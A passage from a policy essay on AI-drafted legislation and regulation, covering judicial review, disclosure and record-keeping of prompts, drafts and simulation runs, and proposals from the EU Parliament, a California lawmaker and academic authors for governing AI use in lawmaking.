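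Ascher and Lewis argue that prejudgment might be easier to prove about a model than about a human official, because someone can prompt a model to defend a decision regardless of the comments. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed" on a critical question, but as far as they know, nobody has ever proved this about a human. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls the broader case against rubber-stamping a model's output reasonable but untested.

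A challenger first has to know that the agency used AI. In an article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules and that the text may not reveal it. Courts also presume that officials did their work properly unless somebody shows otherwise. That presumption was already under strain because some agencies pay contractors to write their rules. Dooling and Potter, in *Regulatory Body Shops*, warn that this practice can weaken an agency's reasoning and, eventually, its own rulemaking staff.

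Two organisations sued in October 2025, one to make the Department of Education disclose how far it used AI in rulemaking, and the other to get records on the development of SweetREX. The SweetREX case was still unresolved in May 2026, according to *Don't Believe the Hype*, a Public Citizen memo (Skerry, 2026). Even an agency that wants to disclose such information may not be able to. Notice & Comment describes a conflict between rulemaking law, which emphasises transparency, and procurement law, which emphasises quick commercial purchases. An agency that bought a tool off the shelf may never have asked the vendor the questions a judge would ask the agency.

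### Why statutes mostly escape

Most of these arguments no longer apply if Congress enacts the same text as a statute. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law needs only a conceivable rational basis, and that legislators may rely on "rational speculation" without evidence. Since 1892, federal courts have also refused to look beyond a bill's signed text to examine how Congress passed it. If Congress required the factory equipment because of a worthless simulation, a company could prove the flaw beyond doubt and still lose, though it would have a good chance of winning if an agency had issued the same requirement on the same evidence. Judges review laws that restrict speech or classify people by race more strictly, so some AI-drafted statutes would still face serious scrutiny.

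European judges ask more of legislators. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement that trucks return to their home country every eight weeks. The requirement was added during negotiations, so the Commission's impact assessment had not covered it. Parliament and the governments could not show that they had enough information at the time to judge whether it was proportionate. The Court upheld most of the other provisions challenged in the same cases.

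This is the closest existing model for judicial review of an AI-drafted law. Under the truck ruling, a court could ask what information legislators had about an amendment's effects when they voted, without needing to know who or what wrote it. A ministry could not make up for missing information by running a simulation after the vote. A simulation run before the vote might satisfy the judges fairly easily, however, since the Court asks whether the information was sufficient and rarely tests its accuracy in detail.

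### What outsiders would need to see

In 1975 British MPs required the Treasury to make its economic model available to the public, and outside forecasters have used it ever since. In France, members of the National Assembly can test changes to the income tax with LexImpact, a simulator built on published code. The best evidence that publication exposes errors comes from academic work that politicians had adopted. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year, and supporters of austerity cited the paper widely. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their unpublished spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. After this and other corrections, the same group of economies had grown by an average of 2.2% a year.

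For an AI-drafted law, the equivalent of the spreadsheet would be several different records.

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Whether another run gives a similar draft | Output varies between runs, and companies retire old models |
| Instructions and retrieved documents | Which choices an official made and which the model filled in | Staff can use a private account |
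| Rejected drafts | Whether anyone considered a different kind of policy | Legislators usually keep early drafts confidential |
| All simulation runs, with their inputs | Whether the published result is typical | Staff can run unrecorded copies |
| Human edits | Which clauses a person actually changed | An unchanged clause may have had careful review or none |

The record of runs is probably the most valuable control. In the earlier example, the best of 100 worthless drafts averaged +$251 million by luck alone. If a ministry chose the best of 100 drafts and published an estimate of +$260 million, readers would need the record of runs to see that luck alone could produce that figure.

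In 2025 Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, submitted eleven questions along these lines to the Office of Personnel Management, which was proposing a rule on the status of federal employees. The organisation asked about prompts and outputs, how the office had procured any AI product, and whether outsiders had used AI on the office's behalf. Ascher concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that argues for disclosure.

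Beyond a published list, outsiders need the code and data to rerun a microsimulation. To rerun a simulation with language-model agents, they also need the same model. A ministry could use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can store, or pay the vendor to keep the old version available. Household tax records have to stay confidential, so somebody with legal access must rerun the analysis. The CBO already handles such data and would be a natural choice if Congress gave it the staff.

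The government can also review a law after it takes effect. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's independent experts scrutinise these reviews as well as the impact assessments that ministries write beforehand, according to the *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*. Skerry's memo recounts that an official advisory body in the United States recommended in 2023 that agencies use algorithms to find outdated rules and wrong cross-references. Public Citizen opposes using AI for this and fears that a related bill in Congress would encourage agencies to weaken rules but not to strengthen them.

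AI can find a wrong cross-reference by reading the regulations, but it can't tell from them whether fewer workers died. To measure that, the government needs records of deaths and a group of factories that the law didn't yet cover. A drafter could provide both in the bill by requiring factories to report accidents and starting the equipment requirement a year earlier in half the regions, chosen by lot. A model could write these clauses in seconds if asked, though a minister may not want to explain to workers in the other half why they have to wait.

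### Proposals for AI in lawmaking

Most current proposals rely on disclosure. In a memo, Skerry proposes that agencies state when and how they used AI in a rule and which system they used, have people verify the results, and publish reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives. This resembles the duty to disclose the data and models behind a regulation, which works because a judge can strike down a rule that rests on hidden evidence. Skerry argues that the 1946 act may already cover much of this, but until a court agrees, an agency risks little by not disclosing its use of AI.

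Politicians may also avoid disclosing that they used AI because opponents can attack them for it. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that in October 2026 opposition politicians attacked South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, for citing Google's Gemini in support of a position on who may attend cabinet meetings. A legislator who used the same answer without disclosing it would have faced less criticism. If nobody checked compliance, a disclosure rule would mostly expose those who followed it honestly to this kind of attack.

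The European Parliament applies such rules unevenly. In November 2026 its president, Roberta Metsola, warned members that AI may help draft amendments but can't replace debate or their own responsibility for decisions. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, whereas members need not do so for speeches or amendments. One member received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and legal experts needed two days to demonstrate the error. The Parliament's administration is writing guidelines on transparency, confidential documents and checking, but binding members may require a change to the Parliament's own rules. The nearest precedent is the Commission's rulebook on impact assessments, which bound the Commission but let it decide when to depart from the rules. Metsola's warning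 is a weaker control because members don't yet have such a rule.

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer general guidance on control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They want a named person to answer for each decision that a model contributed to, and institutions to remain able to do the work without the model. They also want more disclosure as the model's role moves from improving the language to supplying the substance. They follow this advice themselves by disclosing that a model wrote the first draft of their summary table.

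That scale suits a policy paper better than a statute, where language and substance are hard to separate. If a model edits a clause for style and changes "must inspect" to "may inspect", inspections become optional. As guidance for analysts, the principles resemble Circular A-4, but agencies followed the circular largely because OIRA could hold their rules. Fourie and colleagues leave enforcement to whoever adopts the principles.

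Mauro Zamboni, a law professor in Stockholm, would limit AI to supplying knowledge, such as comparing laws or analysing evidence. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), AI may greatly strengthen that knowledge, but legislative judgment, which means choosing between competing interests and taking responsibility for the choice, stays with elected institutions. Defenders of PPBS drew almost the same line between analysts who advised and leaders who decided, and Wildavsky's objection applies again. An analyst who presents only the cheaper of two safety plans has supplied knowledge but has also made most of the judgment. Zamboni's line is a good guide for a legislator who wants to keep control, but an outsider would find it hard to tell from the finished law whether anybody had crossed it.

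Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of California's state assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Legislators could still use AI for research, and the amendment would not ban AI drafting outright. NPR reports that Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether AI had replaced human decision-making. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval.

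Krell's proposal has the strongest sanction of these proposals. It would subject statutes to a review similar to the one regulations already face, but without the written record that judges rely on in those cases. A company that disliked California's factory law could claim that a chatbot had written it, and the state would have to prove that legislators had thought about it. The proposal would not affect legislators who vote for a bill without reading it if a human lobbyist wrote it. A narrower amendment could require the legislature to keep the records listed in the table so that a court could examine them.

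Luo and colleagues propose preconditions for simulations with language-model agents. They say officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, and the people simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. Every important choice should have a name attached to it in the official record. Someone other than the party that commissioned the simulation should validate it, and the people affected should be able to contest it formally. Developers should also publish reports on how they built and tested the simulation and how governments had used it.

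Independent validation is the principle behind the CBO, and the right to contest a simulation resembles public comment on a regulation. Involving the public before the model exists goes further than either, since people normally see a regulation only after the agency has chosen its options. Luo and colleagues worry about misuse as well as error. A government could also use a simulation of how immigrants respond to social programs to find the harshest way to deport them, and publishing the model would make that easier. Full disclosure, the usual remedy for bad analysis, could therefore harm the people being simulated.

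The proposal does not specify who would stop a ministry that ignored the preconditions. Luo and colleagues think that even voluntary guidelines could work while few people build such simulations. That is plausible for researchers but much less plausible for a minister with a bill to pass. Under their rule, the ministry should leave out any group whose simulation nobody can validate, and say so prominently. For the child benefit, this might include parents who avoid government offices. The published result would then have a note instead of figures for those parents, but readers of cost-benefit analyses have usually treated such a note as a zero.
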